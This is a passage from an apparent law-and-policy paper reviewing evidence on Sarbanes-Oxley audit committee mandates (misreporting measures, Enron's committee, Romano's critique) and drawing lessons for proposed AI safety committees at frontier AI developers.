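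This result is hard to reconcile with the 1990 decision, in which the D.C. Circuit read the same restriction as a limit on an exchange's power over its members, the brokers who trade there. On that reading, an exchange that delists a company is not using government authority, so its listing rules do not have to serve the purposes of the Act. Exchanges would then have more freedom than the SEC to set rules for company boards, and much more than the Fifth Circuit's decision leaves them.

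This challenge would not work against Section 301, because Congress wrote the audit committee requirements into the Exchange Act itself. The exchanges' stricter tests of independence are also clearly connected to accounting fraud. An exchange would have more difficulty defending a rule that required AI safety committees. It could argue that investors need protection from companies that misstate how safe their models are, which is close to the Act's concern with fraud. A rule meant to protect the public from the models themselves would be much harder to defend. The Nasdaq vote was close, and another court might disagree, but supporters of a safety committee mandate would probably need an act of Congress even if the NYSE or Nasdaq were willing to adopt one.

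## Whether independent audit committees reduced misreporting

Section 301 reached nearly every company on a US exchange within three years of the Act, so researchers have no similar group of listed companies that it didn't cover. Some instead compare companies from before 2002, when audit committees still varied a good deal. Others test whether companies that the new rules forced to change improved more than those that already complied. Many of these studies try to measure misreporting, meaning financial statements that are materially wrong through error or fraud, which is hard because companies that misreport on purpose try to hide it.

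### How researchers measure misreporting

A restatement is a company's revision of accounts it has already published. Agrawal and Chadha (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, prefer restatements as a measure of misreporting because they come close to an admission by managers that the earlier figures were wrong. Investors also take them seriously, as share prices in the sample fell by an average of 5.6% relative to the market over the three days around the announcement. Agrawal and Chadha had to exclude restatements that involved no error, such as those that followed a stock split or a change in accounting rules. The remaining restatements include only errors that somebody found and the company conceded, and they don't separate honest mistakes from fraud.

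An SEC enforcement action is better evidence of wrongdoing, since the regulator has investigated the company and accused it. But such actions are rarer. The SEC has limited staff, and Agrawal and Chadha expect it to favour prominent cases that will deter others. Studies of these actions therefore cover few companies, which may not be typical.

The third measure, abnormal accruals, covers every company, whether or not anyone has caught it. Accruals are the part of a year's profit that did not arrive as cash. If a company ships goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale adds to this year's profit but not to this year's cash. Managers have to estimate many accruals, such as how many customers will never pay, so they have room to shade the result. The difficulty is that honest businesses have accruals as well, and a fast-growing one has a lot of them. Klein (2000), in *Audit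 Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, dealt with this by using a standard model, first published by Jennifer Jones in 1991, to predict what a company's accruals ought to be:

accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in sales ÷ assets) + c × (plant and equipment ÷ assets)

The calculation has four steps.

1. Subtract the company's operating cash flow from its earnings to get its total accruals.
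2. Estimate a, b and c from all the companies in the same industry that year. Sales growth usually raises accruals, and plant and equipment lower them through depreciation.
3. Use those estimates to predict the company's accruals, and subtract the prediction from the actual figure. The remainder is the abnormal accrual.
4. Ignore the sign. Managers sometimes understate profits, for instance to lower the price before they buy the company themselves.

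In Klein's sample, the median abnormal accrual was about 4% of assets. Some of that may be manipulation, and some is ordinary business that the model fails to predict. Klein notes that any test for manipulated earnings also tests how well the model predicts normal accruals.

A search for abnormal accruals can also miss very large frauds. When WorldCom recorded running costs as investments, it raised its reported profit. It also raised reported operating cash flow by roughly the same amount, because the payments now counted as spending on investments. The gap between profit and operating cash flow barely changed, so such a search would probably have missed one of the frauds that led to the Act.

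### Audit committees before the Act

Early studies produced conflicting results on whether having an audit committee made a difference. Beasley (1996), in *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition*, compared 75 companies that had committed fraud with 75 that had not. The companies without fraud had a significantly larger share of outside directors on their boards, but the presence of an audit committee made no significant difference. According to Agrawal and Chadha, Beasley also did not find that the two groups' committees differed in composition. Klein, however, cites two studies in which companies with an audit committee had fewer problems. One covered 96 companies that the SEC had pursued for manipulating earnings, and the other covered 41 companies that had corrected their accounts.

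*Board Composition and Corporate Fraud* (Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma, 2004) examined US frauds from 1978 to 2001 and found less fraud at companies with more independent directors on the board and on the audit committee.

Klein tested how much independence an audit committee needs, using 687 annual observations of large S&P 500 companies that held shareholder meetings between July 1991 and June 1993. About 43% of the committees consisted entirely of outside directors with no other tie to the company, and about 87% had a majority of such directors. In a 2000 draft, Klein reported that abnormal accruals were larger at companies whose committees lacked an independent majority. There was no detectable difference between committees with an independent majority and those that were fully independent, although the exchanges had just adopted full independence as their standard.

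The result at one half is fragile. In the simplest models, which don't adjust for company size, debt or past performance, it disappeared when Klein moved the threshold to 40% or 60%. Klein concluded that a majority is the critical point because a majority can outvote the rest. But audit committees are small, so very few can be between one half and 60% independent. A result that disappears when a handful of companies change groups may be partly due to chance.

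The final article, Klein (2002), has the same title but reports a broader benefit from independence. Abnormal accruals were smaller where the committee was more independent, and they rose sharply when committees became less independent. The effects were still strongest where outside directors were in the minority. People can therefore cite Klein for the view that more independence is generally better or for the view that a majority is enough, depending on which version they read. In both versions, the worst arrangement was a committee on which independent directors could be outvoted.

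Two studies of restatements disagree about whether companies with independent audit committees restate less often. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) compared 88 companies that restated annual results between 1991 and 1999, without allegations of fraud, with 88 companies matched by size, industry, exchange and type of auditor. Companies with independent and active audit committees were less likely to restate, as were companies with a financial expert on the committee.

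Agrawal and Chadha studied 159 companies that restated in 2000 or 2001, each paired with a company in the same industry and of similar market value that had not restated in the previous two years. They confirmed the finding on expertise but found no relation between independence and restatement. A likely reason is that committees differed too little in independence for the study to detect an effect. On average, about 94% of a committee's members were independent in both groups, and the typical committee was wholly independent. Abbott and colleagues studied the 1990s, before the exchanges tightened their rules, when independence probably varied more.

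| Study | Companies | Measure | Committee independence | Financial expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beasley | 75 with fraud, 75 without | Fraud | No significant difference | Not reported |
| Uzun and colleagues | US companies, 1978–2001 | Fraud | Less fraud with more independent members | Not reported |
| Klein, draft and article | S&P 500 companies, 1991–1993 | Abnormal accruals | Largest accruals where outsiders were a minority; no added gain from full independence in the draft | Not reported |
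| Abbott and colleagues | 88 restating, 88 matched, 1991–1999 | Restatement | Fewer restatements | Fewer restatements |
| Agrawal and Chadha | 159 restating, 159 matched, 2000–2001 | Restatement | No relation | Fewer restatements |

### The case for financial experts

Agrawal and Chadha counted directors as experts if they were qualified accountants or financial analysts, or had experience managing a company's finances. Only 15% of the restating companies had an independent expert on the audit committee, compared with 33% of the matched companies. The gap was wider for the whole board, at 18% compared with 44%.

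Agrawal and Chadha's statistical model turns these gaps into probabilities. If one of two matched companies has restated, the chance that it is the first company is 50% with no other information. The chance falls to 28% if only the first company has an independent expert on its audit committee, and to 20% if only the first has an expert anywhere on its board. These large differences held up when they adjusted for debt, growth and several other features of the companies. Still, two-thirds of the companies that did not restate had no expert on the committee either.

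Other evidence supports this. Among US companies in 1996, aggressive earnings management was less common where audit committee members had financial and governance expertise. Investors also seem to have valued experts before the Act took effect. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, measured share prices over the three days around the appointment of 702 outside directors to audit committees in that period. Prices rose on average when the new member had accounting expertise, but not when the member had other financial experience. The gains were concentrated in companies that already had strong governance, and DeFond and colleagues concluded that an expert helps only in a company that can use one. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* also found price rises for members with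 financial expertise, in 136 announcements from 1990 to 2001, mostly by small Nasdaq companies. Price rises show what investors expected of a director, but those expectations may have been wrong.

Clean accounts could also attract and keep experts, rather than result from their oversight. An experienced accountant offered a seat on an audit committee can check the accounts first and decline if they seem doubtful. An expert already on the committee may notice problems and resign. *More than solely reactive*, a later study of audit committee departures, finds that directors are more likely to leave companies that go on to restate, and that some leave before the problem is public. Agrawal and Chadha took their data from the last proxy statement before each restatement. This excludes board changes made in response to the news, but it doesn't account for an expert who left a year earlier because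 of what was in the accounts.

Companies with independent audit committees may misreport less because of who runs them. A chief executive who wants room to make the accounts look better than they are may also prefer a committee of friends. Replacing that committee by law might not change the executive's behaviour.

All of these studies also examine an older and weaker kind of committee. Before 2002, audit committees typically met two or three times a year, according to Agrawal and Chadha, and they did not have sole control over hiring and paying the auditor. The studies therefore provide some evidence about who should sit on a committee, but almost none about what happens when a committee has the powers in section 301.

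### Using the mandate as an experiment

The new rules gave researchers a way around the problem that companies choose their own directors. When a law forces a company to change its board, the change does not come from the company's own plans. The usual method works like this:

1. Sort companies by whether they already met the new standard before it took effect.
2. Treat those that fell short as the group the law changed, and those that already complied as the comparison group.
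3. Measure the outcome in both groups before and after the deadline.
4. Subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that had to act.

Suppose, in an invented example, that misreporting fell from 10% to 7% of the companies that had to change and from 8% to 6% of those that already complied. The drops are three and two percentage points, so the mandate's estimated effect would be the one-point difference. The other two points would have come from something that affected both groups, such as fear of prosecution after Enron. This estimate is valid only if misreporting would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the mandate, which nobody can observe.

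The audit committee rule forced few companies to change much, because so many committees were already independent. Researchers have had more to study in the stock exchanges' new rules from the same period, which required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Much of the evidence is therefore about boards, and it often concerns company performance instead of misreporting.

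*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) found that after outside directors joined the board, performance improved at companies that were easy for outsiders to learn about and worsened at companies that were hard to learn about. An outside director of a supermarket chain, for instance, can visit the shops and compare its margins with those of its competitors. A director of a company developing an untested drug depends much more on what its scientists and managers choose to explain. Duchin and colleagues suggest that well-informed outsiders can restrain managers, while poorly informed ones may push a company in unprofitable directions. A study that averaged the two kinds of company together could easily find no effect.

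Managers decide much of what outsiders see, so how hard it is to get information about a company can change. Companies that had to add independent directors generally became more transparent, judging by their disclosures, the work of analysts who followed them, and signs of how much more insiders knew than other investors. Transparency is more closely related to misreporting than company performance is, and this is probably the most encouraging result for supporters of mandates. New directors may have demanded better information, or managers may have supplied it because the board now needed it. The extra disclosures could still be inaccurate, but false figures are harder to sustain when more people can check them.

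The share of board activity done in committees also rose after the Act, from 36% to 47%, and companies do not seem to have gained in value as a result. Insiders are absent from most committee meetings, so directors are freer to speak but may have less access to the people who know the business best.

A mandate can also change a board on paper more than in practice. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes research on companies that had to alter their boards. The main finding is that most boards had already suited their companies reasonably well, which leaves less for a mandate to fix. Some companies complied partly by reclassifying existing directors, which raised the share of independent directors without replacing anyone. The author sees some truth in the charge of window dressing, because chief executives can find ways to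 limit changes they dislike. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that, after the Act, companies replaced insiders with outside directors who had social or similar ties to management. Such directors count as independent because the legal tests cover financial, employment and family ties but not friendship.

Companies that comply only on paper complicate any study of the mandate. If half the companies that had to change merely relabelled existing directors as independent or befriended the new ones, the average effect will look small even if real independence works well. That average would understate the effect of independence itself on misreporting, but it may be more useful to a legislature, since some companies will comply only on paper with any rule.

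### Reforms that arrived together

Even a clear fall in misreporting among the companies that had to change their audit committees would not prove that the committees caused it, because other reforms affected the same companies between 2002 and 2005. Executives had to certify financial reports under section 302, and companies had to assess their internal controls under section 404. A new regulator oversaw audit firms, new rules limited the consulting work auditors could sell to their clients, and many companies had to move to a majority of independent directors on the board. Arthur Andersen's collapse also forced its clients to find another auditor.

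Subtracting the comparison group removes the effect of other reforms only if they affected every company equally, and they probably did not. Companies without an independent audit committee in 2002 tended to be smaller, and some of them probably had weaker controls too. A serious test of those controls under section 404 would then have helped them more than it helped the companies that already complied, and researchers would attribute the extra improvement to the committee.

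Audit committees changed in several ways at once, most clearly in their financial expertise. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reports figures on S&P 500 boards from the search firm Spencer Stuart. The share of boards that identified at least one financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% a year later, and the number of experts named rose from 146 to 832. Some of this increase was relabelling, since companies had little reason to name an expert before the disclosure rule applied to them. But nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees were also new to the board, so many companies had recruited from outside. Audit committees also met more than twice as often on average as before the Act.

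If accounts improved at these companies, the cause could be the committee members' independence, their expertise, the extra meetings or their new power over the auditor. These effects are hard to separate because most companies made much the same changes under the Act within a couple of years. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to copy only the committee, without certification, control tests and the audit regulator, than for someone who wants to copy the whole package, because no study has tested the committee on its own.

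### Why less fraud can look like more

Restatements and enforcement actions include only the misreporting that someone detects. The observed rate is therefore the true rate of misreporting multiplied by the detection rate, and a reform can change both the true rate and the detection rate at once.

In an invented example, 120 of 1,000 companies (12%) commit fraud before a reform, and one third of the frauds come to light, so the public hears about 40. After the reform, 90 companies (9%) commit fraud and half of the frauds come to light, so the public hears about 45. Fraud has fallen by a quarter, but the observed rate has risen from 4% to 4.5%. With half of frauds coming to light, the true rate would have to fall below 8% before the observed rate fell below its original 4%.

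Congress intended much of the Act, including the control tests and the channel for anonymous complaints, to help detect misreporting. A rise in restatements just after these provisions took effect could simply mean that companies were finding old errors. A later fall could mean that accounts were cleaner or that auditors and the SEC were no longer looking as hard. Yearly restatement counts are therefore very weak evidence of whether the Act worked, and even weaker evidence about audit committees.

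Undetected misreporting is also a problem for the studies from before the Act. Agrawal and Chadha assume that serious accounting problems tend to come to light on their own and force a company to restate, and therefore that the companies in their comparison group had no such problems. If many problems stay hidden, some of those companies were misreporting too. The comparison group would then resemble the restating companies more than it should, making real effects harder to detect.

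Independent committees could also be better at making a company admit its mistakes. If they prevent some errors and expose more of the rest, the two effects could cancel out, and a study of restatements would find no relation between independence and misreporting. This explanation fits the finding on expertise less well. If experts expose more errors, companies with experts on their committees should restate more often, all else equal, but those companies restate less often. Either experts prevent a good deal of misreporting, or they avoid the companies where it happens.

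Klein's results are a useful check on the others because abnormal accruals can be measured even when nobody is caught. The measure is imprecise, though, since nobody knows how much of an abnormal accrual is manipulation. In the 1990s, companies with independent audit committees tended to have smaller abnormal accruals in Klein's study and fewer restatements in Abbott and colleagues'. The two measures have different weaknesses, so this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

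### What the evidence supports

The research gives reasonable support to a committee with an independent majority, but much less to the rule Congress chose, under which a company is in breach if even one member takes a small consulting fee. In a draft paper, Klein found no benefit from full independence, and Agrawal and Chadha had too little variation in their sample to find one. Roberta Romano bases her complaint that Congress ignored the research on results like these, but they don't show that full independence is useless. A rule that covers every member is also easier to enforce than one that requires enough independent members, which is a sensible reason for it even if making the last member independent adds little.

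Evidence available in 2002 and soon after linked fewer restatements more strongly to financial expertise on audit committees than to independence, yet Congress made only independence compulsory. DeFond and colleagues found that investors valued experts mainly at well-governed companies, which suggests that the benefit of expertise also depends on a company's wider governance. An expert is unlikely to achieve much if the chief executive can ignore them or withhold information from them.

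The premise that independent audit committees eased the conflict of interest in accounting is plausible but unproven. There is good reason to think that companies with bad committees were more likely to have bad accounts before 2002, but nobody has shown how much of any later improvement came from the mandate. The premise that the benefits came from features a legislature can copy is better supported for committee membership than for power over the auditor, which the early studies could not test.

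The finding on information costs should worry supporters of AI safety committees more than any other in this research. Duchin and colleagues studied company performance and whole boards, so their finding may not carry over to safety. But frontier developers look like companies where information is hard for outsiders to get. Much of what matters about a new model is known only to the staff who trained and tested it, and the next model may behave differently. Three independent directors who meet a few times a year could end up relying on the people they are supposed to check. Fan and Nguyen's requirement that every member be an expert in AI safety would partly address this, and it is better supported than independence alone. A statute could go further and entitle the committee to see test results, have its own technical staff and meet privately with the people who ran the tests.

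## When audit committees oversee in substance and when only in form

An audit committee can have qualified members, a written charter and wide legal powers and still have no effect on the accounts. Oversight is substantive when the committee sometimes changes an outcome, for instance by sending back a draft of the accounts or dismissing an auditor whom management wanted to keep, and ceremonial when it only meets, receives papers and approves what management has already decided. Most committees probably do some of each, since much of what reaches them is routine and deserves approval.

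Independence makes substantive oversight more likely, because independent members have less to lose by objecting, but it doesn't guarantee it. A lawyer can establish independence before the committee first meets, by checking facts such as whether members take fees from the company, but substance depends on what the members then do. A wholly independent committee may approve everything, and the hardest questions may come from a large shareholder who fails the independence test. Researchers still mostly study membership, because companies have to disclose it and seldom publish what a committee turned down.

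### Enron's audit committee

Enron's audit committee suggests that having the right members is not enough. In 2001 it had six members, none of them an Enron executive. The chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Another member, Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant who chaired another company's audit committee. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, judged that only one of the six had limited familiarity with complex accounting. The charter required the committee to assess the company's internal controls and discuss the quality of its accounting with the auditor, Arthur Andersen. The committee also gave Andersen the chance to speak without management present.

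Enron's board normally met five times a year. Committee meetings lasted one or two hours, and most directors sat on three committees. The company's two top executives, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, usually attended the audit committee's meetings, and committee chairmen typically worked out their agendas with management by telephone.

On 7 February 1999 the audit committee met in London for about 90 minutes. It had to cover the previous year's accounts, the audit and the internal controls. Andersen handed out a one-page sheet rating the risks in four areas of Enron's accounting, with at least one "high" rating in each area. David Duncan, who led the audit, had noted on his own talking points that many of Enron's practices "push limits". A lawyer for one of Duncan's colleagues told the subcommittee that Andersen had conveyed this to the members, but Jaedicke did not recall it. Andersen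 was facing a criminal trial by then and had reason to show that it had given a warning, so the exact words are uncertain. But the members had the sheet, and none of them objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

The audit committee had the more specific job of reviewing Enron's deals with the LJM partnerships every year. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran these private funds, and the board had waived the company's code of conduct to let him do so. In February 2000 the committee received a single page listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer. The members spent 15 to 30 minutes on the list with the chief accounting officer. A year later they spent about as long on twelve deals. One entry on the second list referred to four "Raptors", complex transactions meant to protect Enron from losses on its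 investments. The directors later insisted they had known of only three.

Enron's staff were supposed to complete approval forms for each deal, usually only a few pages long, but no member of the audit committee ever asked to see one. In *Report of the Special Investigation*, which Enron's board commissioned, Powers (2002) found that some deals had no forms and others had forms without the required signatures. In at least 13 deals, the negotiators for both Enron and the partnership reported to Fastow. If the committee had asked for the forms, it could have learned that the main safeguard was not working.

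The committee also made little use of its access to the auditor. Jaedicke rarely spoke to Andersen outside formal meetings, and the other members the subcommittee interviewed never did. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. About a week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures and would sign off. Jaedicke testified that Andersen usually expressed comfort even in private session, but such sessions achieve little if the auditor is afraid of losing the client.

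All 13 directors the subcommittee interviewed denied that the board had failed in its duties. They said they had relied on Andersen's clean audit opinions and on assurances from management and the company's lawyers, and that people had hidden the problems from them. This defence has some merit. The subcommittee accepted that management had sometimes misled the board, and the directors did not know that Andersen had removed a senior partner from his role overseeing the Enron audit at Enron's request. But they didn't follow up on what they did know. In October 2000, the board's finance committee asked for a review of what Fastow was earning from the partnerships. The head of the compensation committee twice asked a company officer about top executives' outside income, without naming Fastow, and let the matter drop when the officer didn't provide the figures. The directors could have asked Fastow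 himself in 2000, but two of them telephoned him only a year later, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the partnerships. He told them he had made $45 million, and the board put him on leave the next day.

Section 301 would have had a limited effect at Enron. Its fee test would have disqualified Lord Wakeham, whom Enron paid $6,000 a month as a consultant. But he was one of two members with formal accounting training, and the only director who told the subcommittee he had worried that Andersen might be too close to management. The test would probably not have covered donations from Enron or Lay to the institutions where two other members worked. The Act's limits on consulting by auditors might have done more, because Andersen had helped design some of the transactions it audited, but none of these rules would have made anyone ask for the approval forms.

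### What auditors and committee members told researchers

The best-known series of interviews on how audit committees behave was conducted with auditors before and after the Act. Around 2000, Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 36 auditors, who saw management as the main force in corporate governance and often described audit committees as passive. In 2006, for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), they interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms. These auditors found committees much more active and knowledgeable. They met with a committee more than six times a year on average and faced tougher questions than before.

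The auditors reported much less change in two powers that section 301 gives the committee. They said management still drove the hiring and dismissal of auditors. About half also said that discussions with the committee did not help to resolve disputes with management. Often the two sides settled a dispute themselves and then took the settlement to the committee. Management keeps this influence for practical reasons. Managers work with the auditors daily, so committee members tend to trust managers' view of the audit firm. No committee could deal with every disagreement, but when the two sides settle disputes themselves, the committee may never hear of a serious one.

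Directors gave a somewhat more favourable account. Cohen, Hayes and colleagues (2013) interviewed 22 experienced US directors for *The Effectiveness of SOX Regulation*. The directors thought the Act had improved monitoring, and credited its provisions on financial expertise and internal controls. They described different roles for the committee in accounting disputes because they interpreted the law differently from one another, which is surprising, since section 301 makes the committee responsible for resolving these disputes.

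Beasley and three co-authors interviewed 42 audit committee members for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009). Many said they worked hard at monitoring and tried to avoid joining ceremonial committees, though the study qualified this finding in each of the six areas of committee work it examined. The study considered the answers in light of agency theory, which treats the committee as a monitor that protects owners from managers whose interests differ from theirs. It also drew on institutional theory, which holds that organisations often adopt a structure because outsiders expect it. The structure may have little to do with how people work, which institutional theorists call decoupling. Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues use the same concept in a study of how heads of internal audit evaluate corporate governance. Both theories could be true of the same committee if, for example, its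 members monitor internal controls seriously but leave the choice of auditor to the chief financial officer.

A follow-up suggests that the pattern has lasted. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, researchers interviewed 21 partners from the four largest firms, who averaged nearly 27 years of experience. The partners said committees had become more diligent and expert, and that they talked more often with committee chairs between meetings. But they still thought that management often had the most influence in practice over hiring and firing the auditor, and that contentious issues were usually resolved before they reached the committee. Committees also often relied on the auditors to educate them about cybersecurity, because few members knew much about it.

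The interviews covered small groups of volunteers, and the auditors came from the largest firms, whose clients may be better run than most. Committee members have a reason to describe their own work as serious, and auditors see only the part of that work that involves them. The most convincing finding is the auditors' statement that management still chooses them. Auditors said this both in 2006 and in the later study, and they gain little by saying it, since the law gives that choice to the committee.

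### Powerful chief executives and friendly directors

Whether a committee uses its powers may depend on the chief executive as much as on the members. Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, argue that a powerful chief executive can reduce or cancel the benefit of having independent and financially expert members, so that the committee looks effective on paper but is not.

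A chief executive can also influence who joins the committee. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) finds that companies with powerful chief executives are less likely to choose an effective accounting expert to chair the audit committee. Where such experts are absent, powerful chief executives are more likely to use their discretion over the accounts to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. The study found no evidence that the experts avoid these companies. It suggests instead that chief executives influence appointments through informal channels, including social ties with the directors who nominate members, even though the rules bar chief executives from the nomination process.

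Together with Wintoki and Xi's finding that companies replaced insiders with friendly outsiders after the Act, this points to a weakness in any rule about membership. A legislature can ban consulting fees because they leave a record, but it would have great difficulty defining friendship, let alone policing it. A ban on every acquaintance would exclude many of the people who know the industry. This would be a particular problem for AI safety, where experts are few and many have worked together.

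### Signs of substance and what a statute can require

The evidence from Enron and the interviews suggests several signs that an outsider with access to a committee's records could look for.

| Sign | What happened at Enron | What a statute can require |
|---|---|---|
| Private sessions with the auditor | The committee offered them, and Andersen expressed comfort | The sessions, but not a candid auditor |
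| Time spent on difficult matters | 15 to 30 minutes on a year's LJM deals | A minimum number of meetings, but not how well members use them |
| Control of the agenda | Chairmen typically worked it out with management | A final say for the chair, and a right for the auditor to add items |
| Checks on original documents | Members never asked for the approval forms | Access to documents, but not the curiosity to read them |
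| Contact below the top executives | Directors routinely dealt with fewer than a dozen senior officers | Direct access to staff |
| Proposals rejected or changed | Directors recalled only two board votes with any dissent | A record of changes and refusals, but not good judgment about when to refuse |

The signs near the top of the table are easier to require but also easier to fake. Enron's committee would have passed a test based on private sessions. Total hours can also mislead, because a committee could easily meet more often and still neglect the accounts most open to manipulation. *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021), a survey of committee members, found that they spent some of the least time on controls over revenue, although companies have long committed fraud by inventing sales, as in the McKesson & Robbins scandal.

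Rejected and altered proposals are the best evidence that a committee has real influence. A legislature could require the committee to record what it changed, what it refused and which documents it asked for, and let a regulator inspect the record. The legislature should not set a quota for rejections and changes, because members could meet it by refusing proposals nobody cares about.

A statute can also make oversight depend less on the members' initiative. The 1995 rule on illegal acts does this by requiring the auditor to report a serious violation to the SEC if the board fails to do so. A law on AI safety committees could require staff who test a model to send any unresolved disagreement with management to the committee in writing before the company decides whether to release it. Otherwise management could settle the dispute first and present the committee with the result, as the auditors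 described. Management might still pressure the testers into saying they agreed, so the law would also need to protect them from dismissal.

### Powers that a committee never uses

A committee that never overrules anyone may still affect what managers do. Managers who expect it to refuse a proposal may change the proposal or never bring it. An auditor who can take a dispute to the committee also has a stronger position in talks with management, even if the auditor never does so. Some of the private settlements between auditors and managers that look like evidence of a passive committee may therefore have been fairer because the committee existed.

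This is a good reason not to judge a committee by its refusals alone. But an unused power deters managers only if they think the committee will find out what they are doing and is willing to act. Signs of deterrence can appear before a meeting, in drafts that managers softened or plans they delayed until they had approval. Fastow's behaviour suggests that Enron's board did not deter him. By the time the board approved his second partnership on 12 October 1999, he had already agreed on a marketing strategy with the bank Merrill Lynch and approved the document offering investors shares in the fund, which the bank released on 13 October.

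Ceremonial approval can even do harm, because it gives other people a reason to be less careful. When Fastow first proposed the partnerships, an Andersen accountant asked in an email why "any director in his or her right mind" would approve such a scheme. Duncan agreed that it was a bad idea, but he made Andersen's acceptance conditional on the board's approval instead of refusing. The directors then approved the partnerships, reassured by Andersen's willingness to go along.

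## Romano's case against the Sarbanes-Oxley board mandates

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, wrote the best-known attack on the audit committee mandate. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, objects to four parts of the Act that tell companies how to govern themselves. Besides section 301, they are the limits on buying consulting services from the auditor, the ban on company loans to executives, and the certification of accounts by executives. Her argument runs as follows:

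1. Research did not show that these mandates would improve company accounts or performance.
2. Congress passed them in a crisis and ignored the research.
3. Companies differ, so a uniform rule burdens some of them for no benefit.
4. Congress should therefore make the mandates optional or repeal them, and future emergency laws should expire unless Congress renews them.

### Sixteen studies of audit committees

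Because Congress required fully independent audit committees, Romano asked whether they are better than committees with only an independent majority. She collected sixteen studies of audit committee independence. Ten found no improvement from a fully independent committee, one had inconsistent results, and five found an improvement. She considers three of those five unreliable because of flaws in their methods.

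| Result for full independence | Studies of misreporting | Studies of company performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Inconsistent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Improvement | 5 (3 flawed, according to Romano) | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Ten of the sixteen studies go against the mandate, which is hardly the "overwhelming majority" Romano describes. Four of those ten measured things like profits and share returns, whereas Congress wanted the rule to prevent misreporting. Of the twelve studies of misreporting, six go against the mandate and five support it. Her case therefore depends heavily on discarding the three flawed studies, which leaves only two of nine in favour of full independence.

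She also suggests that the favourable results could be due to chance. At the usual statistical threshold, a study has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. If full independence had no effect, twelve separate studies would produce 0.6 such results on average, so five would be far too many to attribute to chance. Two out of nine is less surprising, since chance alone would produce two or more about 7% of the time.

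One of the two remaining favourable studies, which covered 300 companies in 1996, found less aggressive earnings management where the committee was fully independent but no benefit from an independent majority. This is nearly the reverse of what Klein found. An earlier draft had also reported the opposite result, before the researchers changed their statistical model. Evidence this unstable is a poor basis for imposing a mandate or for declaring that one will fail.

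Romano's table also contains a finding that helps the case for the mandate. She lists Uzun and colleagues among the studies that found no link between fraud and the share of independent committee members. But she notes that they found more fraud where more members were "gray" directors, outsiders with some tie to the company. Section 301 keeps many of these directors off the committee.

Romano sometimes claims that the research did not support the mandates and sometimes that it showed they would not be effective. Her count of studies supports only the first claim. Agrawal and Chadha's study had little chance of detecting a benefit because the typical committee in it was already wholly independent, and all sixteen studies used data from before section 301 gave committees control over the auditor. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, questioned critics'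 "received wisdom" about the Act. A lack of proof before a law passes does not show that the law will fail, but it matters more when the law is expensive, so the argument depends partly on costs.

### What Congress considered in 2002

Romano is more convincing on how the Act passed. By late July 2002 the S&P 500 had lost more than a third of its value in a year, and congressional elections were due in November. The House had debated its bill for one day. The Senate took a week, under a procedure that limited debate and amendments. Of the 53 senators who spoke, 23 discussed criminal penalties and only eight discussed the independence of audit committees. None of the 47 speakers in the House debate mentioned audit committee independence.

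The requirement that every audit committee member be independent came from a few witnesses at Senate hearings. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, wanted to end the exception that let a company put a non-independent director on the committee. When a senator asked two governance experts whether every member should be independent, both replied that this was already the practice. In seventeen hearings and the floor debates, members of Congress mentioned only one study of any of the four mandates, and it concerned consulting by auditors.

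Congress deserves criticism for not looking at the research, but that research was not plainly against the mandate. Six of the misreporting studies in Romano's table date from 2002 or earlier, and four of those six favoured full independence. Three of the four are the ones she considers flawed, and she says that several later studies were already circulating as drafts. Even so, a Senate aide who had read the published work that summer could reasonably have concluded that it leaned towards the mandate.

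Oliver Hart (2009), an economist who shares Romano's view of the politics, argues in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* that the Act answered a public need for action in a crisis and did not rest on sound principles. Even Brown (2006), a defender of the Act, admits in *Criticizing the Critics* that its drafting was uneven and that Congress didn't vet it in the usual way.

Romano complains that reformers used Enron's collapse to sell ideas they had been promoting for years. For audit committees, that long history partly supports the mandate. Congress acted hastily, but it mostly adopted practices that regulators and exchanges had been developing since 1940. Its main addition, the committee's sole power over the auditor, had a much shorter history.

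### Whether one rule suits every company

State corporate law mostly sets defaults, which companies can change. Romano points out that no state required fully independent audit committees, and that many companies had chosen not to have them before the exchanges required them. She infers that investors saw little value in them. She also cites research by Klein suggesting that companies in complex or uncertain businesses benefit from directors with inside knowledge of the company, even on the audit committee.

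This inference is only as reliable as the process by which companies choose. Romano believes that states compete for companies by offering laws that investors want, and that the absence of a rule therefore shows that investors don't want it. But managers have a large say in where a company incorporates and what its charter contains, and some would prefer not to have a stricter committee. Brown argues that the Act drew such fierce attacks because it rejected the academic belief that competition between states improves corporate law.

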